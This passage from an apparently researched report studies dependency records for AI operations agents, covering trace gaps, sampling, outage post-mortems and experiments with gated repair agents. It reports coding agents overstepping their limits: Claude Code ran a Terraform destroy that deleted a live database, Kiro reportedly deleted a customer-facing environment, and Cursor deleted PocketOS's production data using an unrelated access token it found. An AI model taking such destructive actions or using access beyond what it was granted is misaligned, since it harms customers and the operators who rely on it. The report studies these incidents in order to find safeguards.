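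Traces from production systems also have gaps. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, analysed 20 million traces from 2021 and twelve hours of traces from 2022. At least one call was missing from the middle of 35% of the 2021 traces and 11% of the 2022 traces. They could detect this because Alibaba numbers the calls within a request. If a trace contains calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1, call 0.2.1 must have existed. The services that made and received the missing call can often be identified too. If call 0.2 went to service B, and service C made call 0.2.1.1, then the missing call went from B to C. Repairs of this kind raised the share of fully connected traces from 58% to 84% for 2021 and from 86% to 99% for 2022.

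The numbering does not reveal calls lost at the beginning or end of a trace, so the true share of incomplete traces may be higher. A call missing from one trace may still appear in the dependency graph, because another request may have used the same edge. An edge is most likely to be missing from the graph when few requests use it or when losses recur in the same place. Both occur at Meta, where Huye and colleagues found that rate limits, dropped records and services without tracing code cut off many branches early. Deeper branches were disproportionately affected, and most of the missing parts could not be recovered.

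### What sampling leaves out

Storing every trace is expensive, so most large operators keep a sample. If the system keeps each request with probability $s$, and $n$ requests use an edge, the chance that the edge never appears in a stored trace is

$$(1 - s)^n$$

provided that the decisions are independent.

| Requests that use the edge | Chance of no record at 1% sampling | Chance of no record at 0.01% sampling |
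|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 37% |

The right-hand column is realistic. For the advertising requests that Huye and colleagues studied, Meta sampled 0.01%, capped sampling at 65 traces per second, and kept traces for 30 days. The shop's nightly billing job runs 30 times in that period. Even at 1% sampling, there is a 74% chance that none of those runs leaves a trace. A 95% chance of recording the edge requires about 300 runs, or ten months.

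Many tracing systems decide once, at the start of a request, whether to keep the whole trace, so the chance of recording a dependency depends on how the programmer divided the job into traces. If the whole billing run is a single trace, its 50,000 database queries are kept or dropped together and count as one use. If the job starts a new trace for each of 1,000 customers, the system will almost certainly record the dependency on the first night.

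An operator may not know $s$ either. *A simple way to get more value from tracing*, an engineer's account of work on one company's tracing system, describes sampling decisions in several parts of the software, some of them unintentional. No document listed them all, and nobody could guess the overall rate without reading all the code involved. Two successive filters that each keep 10% of requests leave 1%, and a limit on traces per second lowers the rate further when traffic is heavy.

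A better solution is to record edges separately from traces. Huye and colleagues built their graph of Meta from logs of which services had communicated, drawing an edge between any two that had done so at least once. The graph had 393,622 edges among 18,500 services. The dataset behind it took up 17 megabytes for 22 months, whereas 30 days of sampled traces took up 13.1 petabytes. An operator that can't store every trace can therefore still store the caller, the called service and the time of the last call. This removes the sampling problem but still misses services that the logging doesn't cover.

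### Checking a record for gaps

Comparing declared and observed edges takes little work because both lists usually exist already. If the network logs show a link that the infrastructure code lacks, somebody has probably added it at run time or by hand. If the code declares a link that no log shows, the link may be obsolete, or it may belong to a job that hasn't run lately. Such differences are normal in large systems. *Complexity at Scale* found that the dependencies around individual services at Alibaba looked different at run time than in static analysis. Observed edges can also vary between runs of the same system, so several runs give a better list than one. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* found between 22 and 30 edges in repeated runs of the OpenTelemetry Demo, with a median of 23.

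The comparison works only if the sources use the same names. *Blast Radius Is a Graph Query* (Kaplankiran, 2026), an engineer's account of the product his company sells, gives the example of a checkout service that appears as a code repository, a running workload and a dashboard label. If the graph treats these as three services, engineers waste time on gaps that don't exist. If it wrongly merges two different services, it mixes up their dependents and corrupts every blast radius that includes them. His company therefore made it hard to merge services by accident.

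Timestamps show which edges may be out of date. Kaplankiran's graph stores when each edge became valid and stopped being valid, and how many discovery runs have confirmed it. Edges go out of date at very different rates, even within one company. Over 22 months, Meta deployed 180,000 new service names and retired 90% of them. A platform for machine-learning models created many of these names automatically. Huye and colleagues found that 7.7% of Meta's ordinary services disappeared within a week and 40% existed for the whole period.

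A single expiry date for all edges would therefore either keep obsolete edges or delete rarely used ones. It makes more sense to compare the time since an edge last carried traffic with its usual interval. Twenty hours without traffic is normal for the billing job but alarming for checkout. Ranking edges by confirmations can also hide rarely used ones. Kaplankiran says that his product lists the most confirmed entries first and cuts off long lists, so a month-end job could end up on a later page. The product does mark these lists as incomplete, and its agents are not allowed to conclude from them that something doesn't exist.

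A component's own measurements can show that the list of its dependents is too short. Suppose the shop's database counts 1,000 queries a minute, but the known callers' counts add up to 940. Either an unlisted program is sending the other 60, or one of the counts is wrong. The check works without tracing code in the unknown caller, but only while that caller is active, so the operator has to repeat it at night and at the end of the month.

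Calls without a visible origin are a similar clue, but many don't indicate a gap. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 of them and found that 15.6% belonged to a user's request but had lost its identifier. Another 53.3% either had not been caused by a user request or had been detached from one on purpose by programmers. Most of the rest came from mismatched settings or from relays with no identity of their own. To find out whether a request causes a suspicious call, their system replays recorded traffic to the service and compares the result with an idle period. For some services, they also attached a test label to incoming requests and checked whether outgoing requests still carried it. Repairs based on such tests cut the share of broken calls from 20.1% to 8.6% in 112 days.

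Dang and colleagues didn't need to repair the detached calls, because the tracing had worked correctly. An agent planning a restart should still count these calls, because a timer-started job that queries the database depends on it as much as a customer's order does.

### Diagnosis without a call graph

If dependency records have gaps, an agent might try to work without them. In *TORAI*, Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026) call services "blind spots" if they should be in the call graph but have no traces. In three systems that researchers often use for tests, they found that 4 of 11 services were blind spots in the first, all 11 in the second and 37 of 64 in the third. Their method looks for the cause of a failure without building a call graph. It measures how far each service's metrics, logs and any available traces depart from normal, groups services with similarly severe symptoms, and then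 looks for signs of cause and effect within each group.

In 270 failures that the researchers caused on purpose, the method ranked the right service first in 77% to 84% of cases, depending on the system. In ten real failures at an internet provider, it ranked the right component first in six and among the top three in all ten. An analysis took 13 to 21 seconds on average in the test systems.

The researchers also removed traces step by step. In the largest system, average accuracy across lists of one to five suspects fell from 89% with all available traces to about 72% when 70% of the traced services had lost theirs, then rose to 83% with no traces at all. They attribute the dip to noise from incomplete traces. A partial record can therefore be worse than none for diagnosis, so an agent has reason to check how complete its record is before relying on it.

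These results concern finding a cause, which is easier to do without a graph than finding dependents. The method could flag the billing job once it had started to fail, even if the job had no traces, but an agent could not use it that afternoon to learn that the job would need the database at midnight. Past measurements might suggest the link, since the job's processor use and the database's query count rise together every night, but a backup that starts at midnight would produce the same pattern. Pham and colleagues also cite evidence that reconstructing call graphs from such data can be unreliable.

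### Fault injection and owners

Controlled fault injection is a more direct test, in which engineers stop or slow one component on purpose and watch what else fails. It can expose any dependency that has a visible effect, including one that runs through a password vault, a shared machine or a data file. Krasnovsky used it to check his models, one of which predicted that checkout would work if at least one of two copies of the product catalogue was running. In one repetition, with only the first copy running, 135 of 800 checkout attempts failed. He could not identify the cause, but the failures showed that the model had left something out. In 17 of the 21 cases without application tracing, the prediction was exactly right.

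A fault injection test has to last until the dependent system needs the missing component. Stopping the database for ten minutes in the afternoon won't show that billing depends on it if billing runs only at night. Cached answers can also hide a dependency until they expire, so a short DNS failure may look harmless. Tests on a copy of the system can find only dependencies that somebody has copied, while tests on the live system can cause the damage they are meant to prevent. Engineers therefore need to run live tests before an incident, starting with a small share of traffic and a quick way to stop.

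The people who own a service can name dependencies that have produced no traffic yet, such as a tax export that runs once a year. They usually know more about what their service depends on than about what depends on it. At Meta, each team controls how it builds and maintains its services, and nobody coordinates the whole dependency graph. The database team may therefore be unable to list the services that depend on its database. The operator will learn more by asking every team what it relies on and using the answers to work out what depends on the database. This takes days, so the operator has to do it in advance too.

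### Estimating how many edges are missing

After these checks, an operator may still want to know how many edges remain unknown. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of edges.

Suppose the service mesh lists 80 edges, the traces list 60, and 48 are on both lists. The traces contain 48 of the mesh's 80 edges, or 60%. If they contain 60% of all edges, the total must be

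$$\hat{N} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

The two lists together hold 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different edges, which leaves about 8 that are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a dependency more likely to be on the other. The mesh and trace lists violate this assumption because they tend to miss the same dependencies. Suppose 30 further dependencies come from old servers that have neither relays nor tracing code. Neither list includes them, so the three counts don't change and the estimate stays at 100, although the true total is 130.

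The estimate is also too low if both sources can in principle record every edge but often miss edges that carry little traffic. The following invented system produces the same three counts.

| Edges | True number | In the mesh record | In the traces | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Quiet | 100 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 160 | 80 | 60 | 48 |

Here 68 edges are on neither list instead of 8. The formula fails because almost all the edges in the overlap are busy ones, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answers, 60 busy edges and 100 quiet ones. But the quiet estimate is based on an overlap of three edges, and it would be 150 with an overlap of two or 75 with an overlap of four.

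Other errors push the estimate up. If the two sources use different names for 8 of the 48 shared edges, the overlap appears to be 40 and the estimate rises to 120. Obsolete entries on one list also raise the estimate, as do sources that specialise in different kinds of dependency. Once an operator has matched the names and removed obsolete entries, the estimate from two traffic-based sources is best read as a minimum.

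The difference matters for the decision to restart. If the lists include harmful dependencies as often as any others, $q$ is 0.92 when the true total is 100 and about 0.58 when it is 160. For quiet edges, $q$ is 0.32, because the two lists together contain 32 of the 100 quiet edges. In the earlier example, a lookup without a warning would then lower the risk of harm from 4% to about 3.1%. If the restart is most likely to harm a job such as billing, the agent learns little from a clean result.

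### What the agent should report

If an agent returns only a list of dependents, the engineer can't judge how complete it is. The agent should also give the source for each dependency and when that source last confirmed it. For example, an agent considering whether to restart the shop's database at 3 p.m. could include these entries in its report.

| Dependent of the database | Source | Last confirmed |
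|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Traces and service mesh | 1 minute ago |
| Front end | Traces, through checkout | 1 minute ago |
| Reporting | Network flow log | 12 minutes ago |
| Billing job | Infrastructure code only | File changed 7 months ago, no traffic in the last hour |

The agent should keep the billing job in the table even though it has the weakest evidence there. When the job next runs matters more than when it was last confirmed, so the agent should check the schedule and add the next run time.

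The report should also list the kinds of dependency the agent did not check. Here, the list might include programs outside the mesh, jobs that run less than once a month, services that share a database password, outside customers, and services that use the database's data without connecting to it. The agent can then follow up on these items, for example by comparing the database's open connections with the list of known callers, searching the scheduler for infrequent jobs, or asking the reporting team who receives its files. If nobody can check an item in time, the engineer at least knows which risk remains.

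"No dependents found" can mean that a source covers the component and recorded no callers, or that the source doesn't cover the component at all. Krasnovsky's software kept such cases apart by returning no prediction when evidence was missing and storing the reason, such as a required call that it could not identify. An operations agent can likewise report a component without tracing code as "not covered by traces", so that a safety check can treat it differently from a component with no dependents.

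## Outages in which an action hit an unexpected dependency

After a large outage, the operator usually investigates how the harm spread and sometimes publishes a post-mortem. Readers can then check whether any record showed the dependency at the time, and whether whoever acted could have read it first. In some cases nobody consulted a record that showed the dependency, and in others no such record existed. Sometimes the harm spread through the content of data, such as a file that had grown too large, which a map of services does not describe. In other cases the action hit the wrong target, or the actor had permission to do far more than the task required. One outage can involve several of these causes, so it makes sense to classify each step separately.

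People and conventional programs, not AI agents, set off the largest of these outages, but the cases are still relevant to operations agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting AI agents on call to automating a control system, because operations work consists of taking actions that keep a system healthy. An automated control system started and prolonged one of the outages below.

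### Wrong targets and excessive permissions

In February 2017, the billing system for S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), was running slowly. An engineer followed an established playbook and entered a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the extra servers supported two other subsystems, an index of the location of every object in the region and a system that allocates space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, during which S3 could not serve requests. Other AWS services that relied on S3 were also disrupted, and customers could not start new virtual machines. S3 returned to normal after 4 hours and 17 minutes.

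The S3 team knew that every request needs the index. But looking up dependents before typing the command would probably have given the engineer no warning, because the lookup would have covered only the few servers meant for removal. To catch the error, the tool had to check the servers that the command actually selected. AWS has since changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses to take any subsystem below its minimum capacity. The capacity check requires a minimum for each subsystem but no dependency graph.

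Even with a complete dependency graph, an agent considering the same action would also have underestimated how long recovery would take. AWS had not fully restarted the index in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restart and its safety checks took longer than the team expected.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 also began with a command that had an unintended effect. The command was meant to assess spare capacity during routine maintenance of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres, but it disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug (Facebook, 2021). A rule requiring a dependency lookup before every change might not have applied, because the command wasn't meant to change anything.

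Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus all went down. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the outage at almost six hours in one analysis and more than seven in another. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports an estimate of about $60 million in losses and quotes the security consultant Fred Cohen, who argued that "no single act should have this level of consequence". He recommended redundancy and fail-safes because every tool has bugs, including the tools that check other tools.

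In February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code destroyed a live system after the record it relied on had changed. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata) describes the incident. Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, lists everything it manages in a state file. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had added a new website to the Terraform setup of his online course platform. He did this against the agent's advice, and it saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He then had the agent run Terraform on a new computer that lacked the state file, so Terraform started creating everything again.

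Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and gave it the Terraform folder from his old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with an older one. It then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file, which now described the live course platform. The command deleted the database and its snapshots, the network and the servers. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

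Fortune (2026) traces this loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. But the older state file described the live platform, so anyone who had read it before the command ran would have found the production database. The agent explained that Terraform should remove the duplicates because Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

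Much less is public about a December 2025 outage that involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. By their account, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system customers used, and Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

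Amazon disputes this account. It says the event briefly interrupted only one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A column, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), reports a spokesperson's explanation that the engineer had broader privileges than he or she realised. According to the column, AWS has also confirmed the deletion, but none of the AWS statements it quotes does so.

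Amazon attributes the incident to excessive permissions and now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Neither side names a dependency through which the harm spread. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether looking up dependencies first would have helped, although commentators often cite it as a warning about agents.

### Recorded dependencies that nobody checked

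On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

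The deletion took nine seconds. It removed the live data and apparently the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this before the data came back. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company has recovered the full database and keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. The two accounts also conflict on permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority, but Abdelwahab lists several narrower types and says this token was the broadest, partly because Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Either way,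 the token was meant for managing web domains and allowed far more than that.

The dependency that made the deletion so damaging was documented. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane quotes this warning. One customer, tlonny, had worried about this kind of accident in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Another, antjanlaban, had deleted the wrong production volume through the same interface eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In that customer's thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee cited documentation stating that such deletions are permanent. An agent could have read these pages in seconds, and it could also have checked which service the volume was attached to.

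When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model writes such an answer after the event, in response to the question. The command itself, which both parties quote, is better evidence.

Railway responded by making volumes deleted through the programming interface recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). With that recovery period, PocketOS would have lost minutes of service instead of a weekend, even if the agent had ignored the documentation.

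A program can also consult the right record too early. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services rely, and programs find it through DNS. One AWS program, the planner, regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three independent programs called enactors write these plans into DNS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how they left the database without an address on 19 October 2025:

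1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and another enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted this one, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

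The clean-up deleted a plan based only on its age, although the address depended on it. A check at the moment of deletion could have shown that the plan was in use. An agent should still look up dependencies while diagnosing a fault, as suggested earlier, but if the diagnosis takes a long time, it has to repeat the lookup for its chosen target just before it acts.

DynamoDB was back in just under three hours, but the wider outage lasted fourteen and a half hours and disrupted services including Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit (CU Boulder, 2025). Much of the extra time came from problems during the recovery. The program that manages the physical servers behind AWS's virtual machines uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases had lapsed that renewals timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this.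 After several attempts, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. A dependency graph could have shown that this program depended on DynamoDB, but not that the program would collapse when the database came back.

Two automatic repairs then made the outage worse. New virtual machines were joining the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, before the machines' network settings had arrived. Health checks failed on working parts as a result, so the automatic response took healthy capacity out of service and left some applications with too little to carry their load. Engineers stopped these errors by turning off the automatic response.

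The other repair concerned Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire, a program replaces it with a new virtual machine. AWS could not start new virtual machines that morning, so the replacements stalled partway and the affected data warehouses stayed unavailable. Operators restored the last of them more than 28 hours after the outage began.

For this kind of repair, the program needed to know not only what depended on the component, but also what the replacement depended on and whether that was working. An agent that plans to replace a component therefore has to trace the dependency graph in both directions.

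### Dependencies missing from the record

The DynamoDB outage also exposed a dependency that AWS seems not to have intended. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login. Redshift looked up each user's groups through the identity service in northern Virginia, even when the customer's data was on another continent. AWS calls this a defect, which suggests that no design document listed it. A log of calls between regions could have revealed the dependency, since the calls were part of normal operation.

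Operators may also overlook what the tools they use during an outage depend on. During the S3 outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public dashboard for two hours, because the program for editing the dashboard relied on S3. It posted updates on Twitter instead.

The same problem did far more damage at Facebook. The company's smaller sites answer DNS queries, and they stop announcing their addresses to the internet if they cannot reach a data centre, which is sensible when one site has a bad connection. But when the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once, and the DNS servers became unreachable although they were still running. The loss of DNS then broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally used to investigate and repair faults. The separate emergency network was down as well, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict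 physical security delayed them further.

Facebook does not say whether any record connected these links. Each was presumably visible in some program or settings file, but an engineer would have had to combine them to see that losing the backbone also meant losing the repair tools. The company had never rehearsed the loss of the backbone, though its regular drills for losing a service, a data centre or a whole region helped it restore services without a new round of crashes.

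An agent could have read a record of these dependencies before the command ran, but once the network failed, it could not have used that network to reach the record or the equipment. An agent meant to handle such outages needs to be able to read a copy of the record and reach the equipment without relying on the system it is repairing.

### Harm carried by data

A database that answers every query on time can still cause an outage if its answers change. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had such an outage on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a permissions change at 11:05 UTC that let database users see descriptions of tables they could already access.

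Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file of features, the traits of a request that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a person or a bot sent it. The query did not specify which of two sets of tables it wanted. After the change, it returned rows from both, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that handles Cloudflare's traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features and crashed when it loaded the file.

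Visitors to many websites saw error pages, and most users could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard. Some customers still used an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who blocked low-scoring visitors therefore turned away real people. Core traffic was largely back to normal after a little over three hours, and all systems were working normally after almost six.

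At best, a service map would have shown that the file-building program read the database and that the traffic software read the file. An engineer who looked up the database's dependents might have learned that the whole network relied on it. But the engineers weren't stopping or slowing the database, so knowing this would have given them little reason to expect a crash. To foresee the crash, they would have had to read the query, notice that it relied on an assumption about the tables, and find the limit in a different program.

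Cloudflare was also introducing the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. That did not contain the damage, because a bad file from an updated part went quickly to every machine in the network. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, which releases configuration and data files in stages, monitors the effect and rolls back automatically. Snapstone can limit the damage from a bad file even if nobody foresees what is wrong with it.

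Knowledge of dependencies did help during the response. Engineers worked out that a storage service and a login service were failing because their requests passed through the crashing software. At 13:05 they switched both to an earlier version of that software, where the fault did less harm. Errors in both services dropped well over an hour before the main repair.

The DynamoDB outage included a smaller case of the same kind. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass an account-data system if requests to that system failed, but the system returned invalid answers instead. These led the support centre to block legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. The designers knew about the dependency, but their safeguard covered only one way it could fail.

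### Which cases count against mapping

The table classifies the main steps of these outages. The answers are judgements based on published accounts, and "unknown" means those accounts do not settle the question.

| Step | Did a record show the dependency? | Could the actor have read it in time? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3: removal of index servers | Yes, the team knew it | Only by checking the command as typed | Wrong target |
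| Facebook: loss of the backbone | Unknown | Yes, but the command seemed harmless | Wrong target |
| Facebook: loss of DNS and repair tools | Unknown | Only before the command | Probably not recorded as a whole |
| Course platform: Terraform deletion | Yes, in the state file | Yes | Wrong target |
| Kiro: reported deletion | Unknown | Unknown | Excessive permission, according to Amazon |
| PocketOS: deletion of data and backups | Yes, in the documentation | Yes, in seconds | Not consulted, and excessive permission |
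| DynamoDB: deletion of the plan in use | Yes, in the live system | Yes, at the moment of deletion | Not consulted in time |
| Redshift: replacement of machines | Probably | Yes | Not consulted |
| Redshift: logins in other regions | Apparently not | No | Not recorded |
| Cloudflare: oversized file | Not in a service map | Only by reading the code | Data content |

Cloudflare's outage is the clearest evidence against relying on a service map. An agent could have read a complete and current map, found the right dependents, and still made the change. The S3 and Facebook outages are evidence against looking up dependencies only before writing the command, because in both cases the command didn't do what was intended. A check on the finished command could have caught the S3 error, but it would not have caught Facebook's unless the checking tool analyzed the command more accurately than the tool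 that failed.

Redshift's unrecorded logins are a reason to distrust existing records, but they also strengthen the case for better ones, since traffic logs could have revealed the dependency. Facebook's loss of its repair tools supports both points, if nobody had written down the whole chain of dependencies.

PocketOS, the deleted DynamoDB plan and the Redshift replacements support a lookup before acting. In the PocketOS case, the actor needed to know what the volume contained; in the DynamoDB case, whether the plan was in use; and in the Redshift case, whether AWS could start new machines at the time. None of them needed a map of the whole system. Two of these facts concern the current state of a component, which a dependency graph does not usually hold, so a rule that made agents read only the graph would have missed both.

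The operators' remedies are further evidence. AWS set a minimum capacity for S3's subsystems, and after the DynamoDB outage it announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Cloudflare chose staged releases, Railway chose delayed deletion, and Amazon chose peer review. These measures limit or delay the damage from a mistake, whether or not anybody knows the dependencies. None of the companies presented a better dependency map as its main remedy. Their choices carry some weight because they had the most detailed knowledge of what had gone wrong. But they may have preferred what they could build quickly, and a limit on one tool is much easier to build than a complete dependency map.

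### What post-mortems leave out

Operators rarely write a post-mortem about a restart that broke nothing, so post-mortems can show how outages happened but not how risky an action usually is.

Suppose an operator's post-mortems for one year describe ten outages that followed restarts, and a lookup would have revealed the dependency in eight of them. In the earlier cost example, a true warning replaced a $200,000 loss with a $10,000 handover, so eight warnings would have saved $1.52 million. A two-minute lookup at $500 a minute costs $1,000. Leaving false alarms aside, lookups would have been worth it if the operator made 1,000 restarts that year, for a total of $1 million, but not if it made 10,000, for a total of $10 million. The post-mortems would be the same in both cases, so the operator also needs to know how many restarts it made to judge whether lookups are worth it.

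Public outage reports also leave out cases in which a lookup prevented an outage. If an engineer looks up a database's dependents, sees that a billing job depends on it and postpones the restart, there is no outage to report. The public record therefore has even fewer cases in which a lookup worked than cases in which nobody did one. Leaving out these near-misses makes lookups seem less valuable than they are, but leaving out harmless restarts has the opposite effect. Only an operator that logs all its actions, including those it cancelled, can tell which effect is larger.

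Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A reader of Cloudflare's post-mortem already knows that one query and one limit mattered. Before the change, that query was one detail in a large system, and a limit of 200 looked generous for a file with about 60 features. Even during the outage, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. ThousandEyes, which measured the S3 outage from many locations but had no inside information, wrongly judged an internal network fault to be the likely cause.

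The same bias affects the classification above. A dependency counts as "recorded" if someone who knew where to look could have found it. It is harder to tell whether an engineer or an agent would have picked it out beforehand, especially in a system with thousands of services. That is one reason to turn post-mortems into tests. A fair test would give reviewers only the records from before each change, include changes that turned out to be harmless, and count both hits and false alarms.

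Most of these accounts also come from one party. AWS, Facebook and Cloudflare described their own outages, with full access to the facts and an interest in how customers would see the companies. Their accounts are detailed and admit serious errors, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone had warned of the dependency earlier. For PocketOS and Kiro, the parties contradict each other on points that affect the classification, such as which permissions were available and how long the interruption lasted.

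A wave of outages in November 2026 hit US air traffic, banks, Microsoft's email and the internal network of the National Security Agency within weeks. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a newspaper report that bank executives and the agency blamed hurried security updates, installed because AI models had found so many weaknesses. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also attributes some of the failures to patches that went wrong, while Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, considers the outages probably unconnected. If the updates were to blame, many operators changed shared systems in a hurry and broke things that relied on them. But there are no post-mortems, and these explanations do not identify which dependencies failed or whether anyone had recorded them, so the outages cannot yet be used as evidence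 for or against mapping dependencies.

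## Experiments with dependency checks, isolation and undo

Post-mortems leave out repairs that broke nothing, but researchers can count those repairs by causing faults in a test system and letting an agent fix the faults. Most such experiments so far have changed several safeguards at once, so it takes some care to tell which one helped.

### Simulating a repair before carrying it out

GuardedAct, the system behind the blast-radius formula given earlier, comes closest to a full dependency check. Cai and colleagues designed it to treat every repair that a language model proposes as untrusted. It works in four steps:

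1. The system collects a diagnosis, the dependency graph and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of actions. Each must be a restart, a drain (moving traffic away from a component), a traffic shift, a rate limit or a configuration rollback, and must name its target.
3. A simulator tries each action on a simplified copy of the system, in which small stand-in programs have the same links as the real services. It replays the last five minutes of measurements and follows the effects through the graph for 60 simulated seconds.
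4. A gate lets the agent carry out actions whose rollback confidence is at least 0.6. The agent hands the others to a person.

In the simulator, a service counts as degraded if its 99th-percentile response time rises by more than 50% or its error rate by more than five percentage points. In the formula, $p(s \mid a)$ is the share of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. The sum includes only services within three steps of the target because a pilot study found that more distant ones accounted for less than 2% of the degradation.

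The researchers caused five kinds of fault, including a memory leak and a wrong rate limit, in a demonstration social network and repeated each 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with three simpler designs over the 500 trials. Collateral damage here means the share of previously unaffected services that degraded after the repair.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Five action types, no simulation | GuardedAct |
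|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed repair | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions handed to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

The simulation took an average of 8.2 seconds per action. At the $500 a minute assumed earlier, that delay costs about $68, which is a weak reason to skip this kind of check.

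It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from knowing the dependencies. The agent in the third column had no simulator or gate, yet limiting it to five types of action cut collateral damage from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total improvement. GuardedAct also acted less often. If the agent in the third column had handed a random 35% of its actions to reviewers, and they had done no damage, its collateral damage would have fallen to roughly 9%. Choosing which actions to hand over would then account for only the remaining four points or so.

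Cai and colleagues do not say what happened after a handover. Recovery had to happen within five minutes and took about a minute on average, so any human reviewer must have been very fast. The trials therefore seem to leave out most of the time and effort a handover takes.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the simulator, recovery fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for the memory leak and the wrong setting. Without the gate, it fell by 14 to 20 points. Removing the blast-radius estimate also reduced recovery. The paper does not report how these removals affected collateral damage. No variant removed only the dependency graph, and an operator would need that comparison to judge the value of its dependency records.

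The recovery rates with and without the gate are hard to reconcile. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, the agent handed over only 5% of its actions and recovery rose to 94%. Removing the gate should have let through only that remaining 5%, yet recovery fell to around 70%. Those actions would have to be extremely destructive to explain the drop, and the paper gives no evidence that they were.

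*Rebooting Microreboot* also found that limiting the types of action agents could take greatly reduced harm. Its agents can take only seven types of action, and a trusted program checks each plan before carrying it out. An action counted as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds. In simulation, an agent with unrestricted command-line tools did harm in 77% of incidents, while an agent limited to the seven types of action did harm in 24%. Having a second agent review the limited agent's plans lowered this to 4%. On a live test system, the unrestricted agent did harm in 27 of 30 incidents and the restricted agent in none of 30.

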